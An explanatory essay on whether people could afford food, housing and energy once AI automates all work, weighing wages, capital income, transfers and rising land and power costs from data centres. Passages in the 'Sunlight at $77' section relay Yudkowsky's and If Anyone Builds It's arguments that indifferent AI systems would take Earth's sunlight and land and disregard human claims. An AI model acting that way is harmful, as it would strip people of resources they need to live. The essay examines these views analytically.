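# Whether people could still afford to live in an economy run by advanced AI

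## The question and the sum that decides it

Advanced artificial intelligence may one day do almost all productive work, from writing software to laying bricks. Most people today live by selling their labour, so if that happens they will need something else to live on. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that the past may be a poor guide to what comes next, even though average wages rose over two centuries as machines took over one task after another. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new tasks the economy creates. People who lost one kind of job to a machine used to find another kind, but AGI in this sense could do that other job too.

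A hopeful reply, now common, is that people may end up with only a sliver of the world's wealth, but a sliver of a vast economy can be a large sum. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this view in *Life after work* and expect even small holdings of capital to pay for a comfortable retirement. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to see all work automated as soon as possible. Whether they are right depends on simple arithmetic, though some of the inputs are hard to know.

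### Ten times richer, or a thousand times poorer

Suppose that people's share of the world's wealth falls from 100% to 0.1%, with AI systems owning or controlling the rest, while the economy and total wealth both grow 10,000-fold. Humanity then has 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 times what it had before. A commenter on the online essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* puts world wealth at $500 trillion, which is about $62,500 for each of 8 billion people. A tenfold increase would bring that to about $625,000 each if the population stayed the same.

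Humans' relative share here, meaning their fraction of all wealth, has fallen by a factor of a thousand, while their absolute wealth, meaning what their holdings can buy, seems to have risen tenfold. Whether people can afford to eat depends on their absolute wealth.

The result depends on the economy growing faster than people's share of it shrinks. If their share has already fallen to 0.1% when the economy has grown only 100-fold, they have a tenth of what they started with. Growth of 10,000-fold would take a long time at any pace yet seen. At 2% a year, about what advanced economies have managed over the past two decades, it would take some 465 years. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from June and July 2026, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected those economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress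 is rapid. At that rate it would take about 190 years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model an extreme case in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. If that pace held, it would take about 66 years. Fifty years of growth at 5% makes an economy only eleven or twelve times larger, so people would be poorer by the end if their share had dropped below about 9%.

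Prices are a bigger problem. If the price of land and energy also rises 10,000-fold relative to other goods, people with ten times the money can buy only a thousandth of the land and energy they once could. Someone who could once afford fifty homes' worth of land and energy could now afford a twentieth of one home's worth.

People's buying power, compared with the starting point, is s × G ÷ p, where s is the human share of wealth, G is the growth of the economy and p is the growth in the price of whatever they want to buy. When a price rises as fast as the whole economy, p equals G and the growth cancels out. Buying power then equals s, which is why it falls to a thousandth in this example, and relative share does matter after all. For anything whose price stays the same, the hopeful reply is right and people are ten times better off. They break even in this example when the price rises tenfold.

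Machines might make bread, pipes and houses for little more than the cost of the land and energy that go into them. But if land and energy made up just 1% of the original cost of living and their price rose 10,000-fold, the cost of living would be 100 times higher even with everything else free. People with ten times the money could then afford only a tenth of what they need to match their old lives. This is probably too gloomy, because it assumes that nobody finds a way to get by on less land and energy. It also takes the price rise as given, though that depends on how badly anyone else wants the land.

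### What the economy runs on

A farm helps show where such a price rise could come from. The farmer's work is labour, meaning physical or mental human effort that produces something of value. The tractor and the barn are capital, meaning productive assets that people can build and own, such as factories and computer chips, as well as shares in them. The field and the sunlight that falls on it are fixed resources. A farmer can invest in a second tractor, but no amount of investment makes the Earth larger or the Sun brighter. To show the difference, Barnett imagines a perfect copy of the whole economy, with every worker, tool and piece of land doubled. Output would then double as well. If only the workers and tools doubled, they would crowd onto the same land, and output would less than double.

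Opportunity cost is the value of a thing in its best alternative use. A field that would earn $500 a year under wheat might earn $50,000 as the site of a data centre. Growing wheat there then has an opportunity cost of $50,000 a year, and anyone who wants to do it has to match what the data centre would pay. Food can therefore become expensive even with excellent farm machinery. In Barnett's long-run version, AGIs need hardware, which requires land and materials, and a large enough population of AGIs could bid up the price of land until food is expensive. This could happen without anyone being hostile. Time has an opportunity cost too. An hour that an electrician spends painting a fence costs her whatever she could have earned from wiring.

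Full automation means that machines can do every productive task as well as people and at lower cost. If a robot lays bricks perfectly but costs ten times a bricklayer's wage, the bricklayer stays in work.

The labour share is the fraction of total income paid as wages, and it can fall while wages rise. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it drops from 60% to 45%, but total wages would return to their starting level once the economy had grown by a third. The labour share could even approach zero without anybody taking a pay cut. If a worker keeps earning $30,000 a year while income per head climbs from $50,000 to $30 million, the labour share falls from 60% to 0.1%. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an essay about the French economist Thomas Piketty's work on inequality, treats this as one of two routes to a vanishing labour share. The other is that labour becomes worthless,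 however much capital there is. We therefore can't tell from a labour share near zero whether workers can afford to eat. The essay is also sceptical of the first route, because it requires capital to keep earning a good return however much of it accumulates, and a need for land would make that harder.

### The affordability test

Whether a particular person can afford to live comes down to one line:

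w + rK + T ≥ h

- w is what the person earns in wages over a year, after tax.
- K is the value of the capital the person owns, and r is the yearly return on it after tax, losses and wear. At a return of 4%, $100,000 of shares brings in rK = $4,000.
- T stands for transfers: income that comes without selling work or owning assets, such as a pension, a public dividend or charity.
- h is habitat cost, the yearly cost of what keeps one person alive and healthy. It covers food, water, air, shelter, a tolerable temperature, energy and the space all these need.

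The left side is based on the sources of income that Barnett and colleagues list to explain how people could prosper while wages collapse: work, investments, rent and government payments. Homeowners can count the rent they save as part of rK if h includes rent.

Suppose Ana earns $2,000 a year in wages, owns $100,000 of shares returning 4%, and gets a public dividend of $2,000. Her income is $8,000, just enough to live on if habitat costs $8,000. Full automation then cuts her wage to zero but quadruples the value of her shares, which now pay $16,000 a year. With the dividend, her income is $18,000. She is comfortable if habitat still costs $8,000, but if competition for land and energy has raised the cost to $40,000, she can't afford it even though her income has more than doubled. Her neighbour Ben owned no shares, so his only income after automation is the $2,000 dividend, and he can't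 afford habitat even at $8,000.

The test has to be applied to each person separately. The average of Ana's and Ben's incomes is $10,000, which would cover $8,000 of habitat for each of them, but Ben does not receive the average. The test also has to hold in later years, because Ana could sell shares to cover a bad year but would then start the next one with a smaller K.

A subsistence wage just covers habitat cost without any help from capital or transfers (w = h). Wages below that level would be fatal only for people whose capital and transfers failed to fill the gap. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall that far within 20 years, but adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments and charity.

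### Three questions that get mixed up

People who argue about life after AGI are often answering different questions. Some ask whether people will stay equal to one another. Others worry about whether ordinary people, or people in general, will keep any power over what happens. The affordability test is about a third question, whether people can pay to stay alive and healthy, and its answer can differ from the other two.

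The discussion under *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* has examples of all three. One commenter wrote that owning a whole planet would hardly improve anyone's life compared with owning half of one, and inequality on that scale need not leave anyone hungry. Another thought that abundance would probably meet everyone's material needs "if humans retain control". Someone replied that a society frozen in place would be bad even if those needs were met, which is a point about power and change more than about money. People could also be perfectly equal and all unable to pay for food, if machines had outbid them for the use of land and each person held the same tiny claim on it.

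Still, equality and power affect some terms in the sum. Fixed resources go to the highest bidder, so a wide wealth gap, whether between people or between people and machines, can raise h for the poorest. Whoever writes tax and property law sets T and decides whether K stays with its owner.

### How near full automation might be

Nobody knows when full automation will arrive, and most surveys cover something short of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, the median AI expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, put the middle date at 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century, the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and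 60% by 2065. But AGI in that survey covers only non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as human labour, so full automation would presumably come later. The research group AI Impacts came closer to full automation by asking 1,580 AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to rely on either. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they may be out of date. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little progress in the 18 months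 to October 2026. In a newer poll, from October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of researchers said that AGI already exists, but the poll had only 103 respondents and concerned only intellectual tasks. A group of economists whose forecasts came out in March 2026 were far more cautious. Even with rapid AI progress, their median forecast, reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, has 55% of American adults working or looking for work in 2050, against about 63% in 2025.

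### The order of the checks

None of these dates settles whether people could afford to live after full automation. Answering that takes seven checks. The first four supply the numbers for the test, and a shortfall in wages doesn't have to mean failing it if capital or transfers make up the difference. A failure in any of the last three can leave people unable to afford to live even if the numbers add up.

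1. Cost: what h comes to, and how much of it is land, energy and other things that investment cannot multiply.
2. Wages: how much of h people could still earn by working alongside cheaper machines.
3. Capital: how large K has to be to cover the rest, and whether its income grows as fast as h does.
4. People without capital: who would pay T to those who own little or nothing, including those who live in countries that own little.
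5. Security of ownership: whether people would keep what they own, or lose it to expropriation, meaning that someone takes it without consent or fair payment, by force, by law or by a tax designed to do the same.
6. Control of assets: whether owners could still direct what is legally theirs when AI systems run it for them.
7. The shared environment: whether the air, the climate and the sunlight stay fit for human life, since nobody can buy these alone, however large their income.

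## What a habitable environment would cost

### What one person needs

A human body runs on about 100 watts, which it gets from roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Growing that much food takes very little land if the person eats only corn. Purdue University (2026) puts the yield of average Indiana farmland at 208 bushels an acre, or about 19 million kilocalories. That is enough to feed 25 people for a year, so each would need about 0.04 acres (160 square metres). But nobody would stay healthy on corn alone, and real farms also grow vegetables, fruit and animal feed, and lose part of every crop. The world has about half an acre of cropland per person, plus pasture.

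Air is currently free, but people also need water, living space and energy. Two or three litres of water a day are enough to drink, but the World Health Organization puts the total at 50 to 100 litres once washing, cooking and sanitation are included. England's housing standard sets a minimum of 37 square metres for a one-person flat with a shower. Heating, cooling and lighting take far more energy than eating does. Home energy use in the United States averages about 1,000 watts per person, ten times the energy in their food, though people in mild climates and well-insulated homes use much less.

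### What it costs today

The US government's poverty guideline for a person living alone was $15,650 in 2025. It rests on a crude calculation from the 1960s, when officials multiplied the cost of a cheap diet by three. The government has raised the result with inflation ever since, but doesn't adjust it for local rents. In 2025 one person could get at most $292 a month in food stamps, or about $3,500 a year, an amount based on a frugal but adequate diet. Subtracting that from the guideline leaves about $12,000 for housing, power, water and everything else.

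People survive on much less. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, about $1,100 a year, after adjusting for what money buys in each country. But United Nations agencies put the average cost of a healthy diet in 2024 at $4.46 a day, so someone living on $3 couldn't afford one even with free housing. Habitat cost (h) has to cover health as well as survival, so $15,650 is a reasonable estimate for a rich country, though a frugal person in a cheap place could manage on perhaps half that.

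### The part machines can make cheaper

Most of that money pays for things people make or do. American farmers receive about 16 cents of every dollar shoppers spend on food, and the rest goes to processing, trucking, shops and restaurants. Much of the remaining budget pays builders, plumbers and the staff of water treatment plants. If machines did all this work, and also built and repaired the machines, the price of these things would fall towards the cost of the materials, energy and land needed to produce them.

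Land is currently a small part of the cost. Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 Per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026) gives the average cash rent for American cropland as $160 an acre, so the half acre used to produce one person's food rents for $80 a year. A single-storey home of 37 square metres covers about a hundredth of an acre, which would cost about $60 to buy at the average cropland price of $6,020 an acre in USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026).

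City sites cost far more because many people want to live in the same place, often to be near a job, and planning rules limit how many homes can be built there. If a third of a $7,000 yearly rent pays for the site, land makes up about $2,400 of the $15,650 bill, or 15%, and nearly all of that is for the city plot. Full automation might reduce this part of the bill, because people who no longer worked could move somewhere cheaper, as long as nobody else wanted the cheap places.

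An AI business might want land that now grows crops, and a landowner with two offers will normally take the higher one. So h depends on how much an AI business could pay for an acre and whether it would ever have to pay that much.

### An acre of corn against an acre of chips

In August 2025 Casey Handmer, who founded the solar-fuel company Terraform Industries, estimated how much land a solar-powered data centre needs in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Solar panels in Texas produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a data centre that draws one megawatt day and night needs four megawatts of panels, which cover about four acres. To keep the chips running 99.99% of the time despite short winter days and cloudy weeks, Handmer multiplied the panels by 2.5 and added a day's worth of batteries, which brings the total to ten acres per megawatt.

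An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, takes about a kilowatt by Handmer's reckoning. Ten acres therefore run 1,000 chips, and one acre runs 100. (Handmer said in the interview that an acre would support a thousand humans' worth of thinking, counting one chip as one person. On his own figures it should be a hundred.)

On 28 November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At a hundred per acre, H100s rented out for all 8,760 hours of the year would bring in about $2.6 million per acre. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. Those prices would bring in $2.4 million and $3.1 million per acre, respectively. The newer B300 rented for $10.85 an hour. If each needs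 two kilowatts, an acre of B300s would bring in about $4.8 million a year.

So an acre of H100s takes in 16,000 times what the same acre earns in farm rent. The comparison is unfair because farm rent is what is left for the landowner after the farmer has paid for seed, fuel and tractors, while the $2.6 million has to pay for the chips. Patel guessed that the chips for a five-gigawatt site would cost $250 billion, and Handmer thought that sounded about right. That is $5 million per acre. Panels at a dollar a watt add $1 million, and batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour add about half a million. If investors want 10% a year, the chips last five years and the rest lasts twenty, the yearly bill is about $1.5 million, which leaves $1.1 million before staff, repairs and idle time.

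That surplus depends heavily on how much the chips are used and what they rent for. If they are idle a fifth of the time, it falls to under $600,000. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents had risen 35% since January 2026, citing figures from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. If that rise were reversed, the price would fall to about $2.20, and with a fifth of the hours idle the acre would earn almost nothing beyond its costs. Rents on the newest chips may already be falling. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis saw contract prices for B300s and the related GB300s drop 10% in November, although Elon Musk replied that large, well-connected clusters were getting more expensive.

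Even a data centre with thin profits could outbid a farmer, because land is a small part of its costs. An extra $160 an acre would add about 0.02 cents to the hourly cost of running a chip. Rent of $100,000 an acre, more than 600 times what the farmer pays, would add 11 cents.

### Why the farmer still has the land

Companies building data centres could pay that much, but at present they don't have to. Handmer guessed that 50,000 acres in Texas would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, around 0.1% of the price of the chips. At $250 million, that is $5,000 an acre, less than the average price of cropland. An AI company with a choice of sites has no reason to pay more for one than another would cost, and there is a lot of dry, empty land.

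Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, expect the world's data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Running all of them on Handmer's recipe would take 1.1 million acres, compared with Nevada's total of about 70 million. Demand would have to grow to about 350 times its 2030 level, or double more than eight times, before it required as much land as the United States has under crops. Solar power has been growing exponentially. In *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, Clamons calculates that if it kept growing at its current rate, it would absorb more light than the whole planet receives by about 2070, though he thinks growth will probably level off sometime this century.

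Several things could bring the value of the two acres closer together. If chips became plentiful, competition would push their rent down to the cost of providing them, eliminating the surplus. Nuclear reactors or solar panels in orbit could supply power without taking up fields. Better chips could narrow or widen the gap, because they do more computing per acre. That reduces the land needed for a given job, but it also makes each acre worth more if demand for AI keeps growing. The worst combination for people would be cheap chips, unlimited demand for what they produce, and no spare land. Land would then be the scarce input, and landowners would collect the surplus instead of chip makers.

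Its effect on h depends mostly on how people get their food. Handmer, who reviewed Clamons's essay, points out in its footnotes that the best plants turn about 1% of the light falling on them into stored energy, and that solar power can do useful work about 100 times as efficiently as plant matter. Factories could use solar power to make food, and the Finnish company Solar Foods already makes protein from microbes that feed on hydrogen. If such a factory turned a fifth of its electricity into food energy, supplying the 100 watts one person needs would take 500 watts of electricity, or a two-hundredth of an acre on Handmer's recipe. Nobody has shown that people could stay healthy on such a diet alone.

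The table shows one person's yearly land bill at different rents. Each column includes a fiftieth of an acre for a single-storey home and the panels to power it.

| Yearly rent per acre | Eating as the world does now (0.52 acre) | Living on corn (0.06 acre) | Food made with electricity (0.025 acre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 (today's cropland) | $83 | $10 | $4 |
| $10,000 | $5,200 | $600 | $250 |
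| $100,000 | $52,000 | $6,000 | $2,500 |
| $1,000,000 | $520,000 | $60,000 | $25,000 |

Someone who could spend $10,000 a year on land could therefore pay rent of up to about $19,000 an acre with today's farming, or $400,000 with food made from electricity. The rent in the table's bottom row is close to the surplus an acre of fully rented H100s would earn now. At that rent, even the most frugal diet in the table would cost more than the US poverty guideline. But today's surplus exists because chips are scarce, and it would probably shrink long before chips filled the land.

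### What the highest bidder would pay for power

Electricity is mostly a manufactured good, because solar panels and batteries cost far more than the land they sit on. On the assumptions above, an off-grid solar farm can supply almost uninterrupted power for about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the roughly 17 cents American households paid in 2025. As long as people can build more supply, the price shouldn't stay far above the cost of building it over the long run.

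When electricity suppliers can't build fast enough, the highest bidder sets the price, and AI companies can bid very high. An operator who already owns an H100 earns $2.95 for each hour it runs, and the chip uses about one kilowatt-hour in that time. The operator would pay almost $2.95 for that kilowatt-hour, about 17 times the household price, before switching the chip off. Handmer made the same point to Patel. He said electricity was such a small part of the cost of serving an AI model that if its price rose a hundredfold, the company could cover the increase by adding $10 to a $100 subscription. He thought these companies cared whether they could get power and hardly cared about its price.

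A household would be much worse off. At $2.95 per kilowatt-hour, the 1,000 watts an average American uses at home would cost about $26,000 a year.

### Sunlight at $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, argues that AI systems spreading into space wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight merely because they had plenty of other energy. He is answering people who expect the solar system's energy to be so abundant that nobody would bother with Earth's. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. AI systems that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would have to give up that fraction of their energy to let the sunlight through. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. That is about $77, and Arnault won't send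 you $77 just because he can spare it.

Having something Arnault wanted wouldn't be enough either. Yudkowsky imagines trying to sell him an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault might like the cookie, but he can buy one elsewhere for far less. Similarly, people would have to offer AI systems something that the systems valued more than the sunlight they gave up for it, and that they couldn't make themselves using less sunlight.

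The argument is right that a seller would charge as much for Earth's sunlight as it is worth in other uses, even though it is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. But the argument applies to people who ask for the sunlight as a gift or offer easily replaced goods in exchange, not to people who own assets. If Arnault owned the sunlight and you had $77, he might well sell it to you.

If every unit of sunlight in a solar-system-wide economy is worth the same, Yudkowsky's own fraction implies that people need only one part in 2.2 billion of that economy's income to buy all the light that reaches Earth. If they still had 0.1% of the income, as in the example of a tenfold gain in wealth, they could pay for Earth's light two million times over. Keeping Earth habitable would cost more than the light alone. If Anyone Builds It, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*,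 notes that a gap in the collectors would have to follow Earth around its orbit, and that heat from the panels would overheat the planet unless someone aimed it elsewhere. A margin of two million leaves plenty of room for these extra costs, provided that AI systems respect what people own.

A habitable environment would be far harder to afford while the AI economy was still confined to Earth. Cropland covers about a tenth of the world's land. Suppose every acre were equally valuable to machines and rent from land made up most of all income. People would then need about a tenth of that income to keep farming as they do now. With 0.1% of it, they could afford only a hundredth of their fields. Food made with electricity would cut the land they needed to about 0.5% of the total, still five times what they could afford. People would be at greatest risk after machines had filled the Earth but before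 they had moved much of their work off it. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that AI would use up the Earth early, because it would start there and waiting would delay its other goals.

People need only a small fraction of the sunlight reaching Earth, so a common argument is that an AI could easily spare it. Clamons puts that sunlight at about 122 million gigawatts. At 100 watts each, 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts of food energy, or about one part in 150,000. If the food comes from plants that capture 1% of the light, growing it takes 80,000 gigawatts of sunlight, or about one part in 1,500. People also need power for their homes.

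If Anyone Builds It answers that an AI would give up the 800 gigawatts only if it cared about that more than about anything else it could do with them. Most people could easily supply the nearest anthill with sugar, but almost nobody does. This is a convincing reply to those who expect charity from an indifferent AI, but it doesn't apply to someone who can pay the going rate for the power. That rate need not be negligible, since a hundred watts would run a tenth of an H100, and renting that tenth currently costs about $2,600 a year.

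### Have data centres made life more expensive already?

The clearest evidence that data centres have raised electricity costs comes from PJM, which runs the electric grid for about 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions that set how much power stations are paid to be available when needed. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024, $269.92 for the next year and $329.17 for the year after that. PJM's independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and planned data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year starting in June 2025, 63% of the total. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

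PJM also pointed to the closure of old power stations and to changes in its auction rules, and the monitor agreed that some of the rules had raised the price. New power stations had also waited years for permission to connect. Handmer expected electricity prices to rise and blamed regulation, saying that environmental reviews could delay a solar farm on private desert by four years. These explanations are compatible, because rising demand raises prices a lot when rules or slow construction keep supply from growing with it.

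Economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle published a more reassuring finding in 2025: between 2019 and 2024, American states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. Much of a power bill pays for poles and wires, and a new data centre helps to cover those costs. The economists attributed most of the price rises to other causes, including ageing equipment, wildfires and the price of natural gas. Their data end before the high PJM prices reached household bills in June 2025. The two findings can both be true, because new customers lower everyone's power prices while the grid has spare capacity and raise them once that capacity is used up.

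Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, may show how their effect on household bills changes as demand grows. The legislature's audit commission found in December 2024 that data centres were covering their own electricity costs. It also estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation. The top of that range is $444 a year, nearly 3% of the poverty guideline.

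Forecasts of data centres' water use are striking, but there is little evidence about the effect on household bills. Candelon and colleagues warn that data centres in Texas could use as much as 399 billion gallons a year by 2030, up from 49 billion in 2025. That is about 35 gallons a day for every Texan, compared with about four now. The 2030 figure is the top of a range, and it comes from an opinion piece about business strategy that gives no prices. A shortage could still hurt individual towns, since water is expensive to move.

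American cropland has gained 48% in value since 2020, according to the USDA, but the timing suggests AI wasn't the cause. The biggest jump, almost 14%, came in the year to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the rise in the latest year was only 3%. Average cash rent fell by a dollar in 2026, and farmers and ranchers are still the main buyers, according to Farm Policy News. If developers were bidding up farmland in general, land on the edge of development should be rising fastest. But Purdue University found that such land in Indiana lost 6% of its value in the year to June 2026, when it was worth $27,260 an acre, more than twice the price of ordinary farmland.

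Powell (2026), writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, lists energy projects among the causes of rising land prices in certain areas. In a survey of Illinois farm managers, reported in Shaw Local's *Traditional cash rent leases down in 2026* (2026), 93% had a wind or solar project on a farm they managed and 10% had dealt with a data centre project. Andy Masley, who defends data centres against complaints about their use of land, described a farmer in Loudoun County, Virginia, who sold a mediocre hay field for ten times its farm value. In the same passage, quoted by Willison (2026), Masley argues that such sales don't threaten the food supply, because American farmers sold off an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024, 77 times what data centres will occupy in 2028, and grew more food than ever on the rest. He is right about the present, but his count covers only the data centres' own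 property, and in Handmer's design more than 99% of the land goes to the solar farm around them.

### How failure would look

People might see decades of falling prices before they could no longer afford their habitat. About $2,400 of the $15,650 budget pays for land. If automation cuts the cost of everything else by 90%, the total drops to about $3,700. If rents on land then rise by 6% a year, the total passes $15,650 again after 31 years, with land making up more than 90% of it. A retiree living on fixed dividends of $15,000 a year would feel rich for most of that time, but would then run short as food, rent and power kept rising. A retiree whose dividends grew as fast as the rents would not run short.

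The average price level would be a poor warning, because cheap gadgets and services could hide rising land and power costs for years. Farm rents would be a better one, because they reflect what land earns now, while sale prices also include guesses about the future. A spike in power prices that ends when new solar farms and power stations open is caused by slow construction. Prices that stayed high while builders were free to build would be much more worrying, because that would mean they were running out of places to put solar panels.

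## What human wages could still pay for

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and has no other income needs to take home $7.83 an hour to reach the American poverty guideline of $15,650. Most full-time workers in rich countries earn several times that. Economists who have modelled wages once machines can do every job get results ranging from higher than today's to almost nothing. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about what production needs besides labour.

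### A thousand times as many workers on the same land

Barnett starts from a formula that economists have used since the 1920s:

output = A × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which in this formula is a × output ÷ labour.

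Barnett counts every AGI that can do any job as another worker. Suppose AI multiplies both labour and capital by N while the amount of land stays the same. Output is multiplied by N^(a+b), which equals N^(1−c) because the exponents add up to 1. But there are N times as many workers to pay, so the wage is multiplied by N^(1−c) ÷ N, or N^(−c).

How much this hurts depends on c, which is also landowners' share of all income. In the table, N = 1,000.

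| c | Wage afterwards, with the same technology | Rise in A that would undo the fall | Years this takes at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 87% | 1.15 times | 14 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 2 times | 69 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 16 times | 278 |

An AI workforce that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years, which would leave much less time for technology to improve. To hold wages steady, technology would have to improve by 7% a year if c = 0.1, and by 32% a year if c = 0.4.

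In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell notes that natural resources earn only a small share of income today. That puts the present economy near the top of the table, and Trammell thinks the drag on wages is weak in any economy fairly similar to it. An economy with a thousand times as many workers might be very different. The bottom row would better fit a farming society. Barnett cites as a precedent the thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, when growing populations on scarce farmland kept pushing wages back to subsistence.

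Wages could also fall sooner, if AGIs multiplied faster than the railways, factories and roads they needed to work with. With a = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut the wage to 6% of its earlier level. Barnett notes that the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge job. But AGIs could also help to build railways and do research, so Barnett considers this version of the argument imprecise. He expects technology to keep wages up for many years, possibly long after AGI arrives.

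That can't go on forever, because productivity has physical limits. If A grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the N^(−c) term pulls wages down as N grows. Barnett puts the chance of wages below subsistence at 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are guesses, since the formula has no dates. They would be higher, but technology might keep raising pay, laws might protect human jobs, some customers might prefer people, and it might be a while before anyone trusts AGIs to manage things.

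Trammell's essay finds two conditions for wages to fall reliably: doubling labour and capital must less than double output, and machines must be near-perfect substitutes for people. Barnett replied below the essay that these are almost exactly the conditions in the earlier article. The two differ mostly about how likely the conditions are. Trammell also argues that if land isn't limiting production, a kilowatt-hour of electricity that can do an hour's skilled work is worth a lot, and the owner of the power station will charge accordingly. This corrects the common argument that nobody will pay a decent wage if a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour.

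*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now raise the average American wage, though perhaps not in every industry, while further reducing the labour share. That share had already fallen from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. The estimate assumes that doubling labour and capital doubles output. Barnett drops this assumption once land runs short.

### What the wage buys

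A steady wage may not be enough if rents are rising. In Barnett's formula, the rent on an acre is c × output ÷ land. Dividing the wage by the rent gives (a ÷ c) × (land ÷ labour), which does not depend on A. So a thousandfold increase in workers cuts the land a wage can rent to a thousandth, no matter how small c is or how fast technology improves.

Suppose c is 0.1 and technology doubles, so that a worker on $30,000 a year still earns $30,000, while the annual rent on cropland rises from $160 to $160,000 an acre. The 0.52 acre that now feeds and houses one person would rent for $83,000 a year, far more than the worker earns. If food were made from electricity, one person would need only 0.025 acre, which would rent for $4,000 a year. Inventions that let people live on less land could therefore matter more to wage earners than inventions that make everything more productive.

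The formula is probably too pessimistic here. It assumes landowners collect the same share of income however large the economy gets, but their share would fall if machines moved into orbit or came to need little land.

### Wages that follow the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) leaves out land and gets a much milder result. In his model, either people or computers can do each kind of work, and replicating each kind takes a certain amount of computing power. AGI means that this amount is finite for all work, including physical work and therapy, though it might still be enormous for some jobs.

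Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, doing science or moving goods. If the amount of it stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work is work the economy can grow without, though people may like having more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, design and possibly academic economics.

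As computing power expands, computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. People can still do some of this work alongside them. But computing and labour, which used to make each other more productive, now just add to each other's output, so a worker is worth the computing they save. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes ten chip-hours, that hour earns the price of ten chip-hours. People with several skills earn most by doing the work that takes the most computing to replace.

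Supplementary work that stays human pays less than this. If it paid more, somebody would automate it. According to Restrepo, nobody does because so many people are available for the work, and their wages are so low, that automating it would save too little to be worthwhile.

The model doesn't show whether the resulting wage would cover anyone's habitat, but current chip prices give a rough idea. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2.95 an hour. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, the equivalent of 10 to 1,000 H100s. An AI might need far fewer, since it needn't copy the brain's methods. The table shows the most a person could earn for 2,000 hours of work before a machine became cheaper.

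| Chips needed to replace one worker | At today's rent | At a tenth of today's rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,900 | $590 |
| 10 | $59,000 | $5,900 |
| 1,000 | $5.9 million | $590,000 |

In the bottom row, automating a $60,000 job would cost $5.9 million, so that work stays human for now. In the top row, people are already well below the poverty guideline. Restrepo expects the price of computing to fall during the transition and then level off at the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. Wages would level off with it, while output kept growing.

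Labour's share of income would meanwhile fall toward zero. Eight billion human brains, each performing 10^18 operations a second, together perform roughly 10^28, and Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54. If income were divided in proportion to computing power, people's work would earn less than one part in 10^25 of the total.

The transition could be hard on workers. If a shortage of chips limits automation, it spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout, although workers in a given trade go through bad periods. If chips are plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, a safe job can suddenly be automated. Workers who lose their last hard-to-automate task this way also lose the premium they had earned for being the only ones who could do it.

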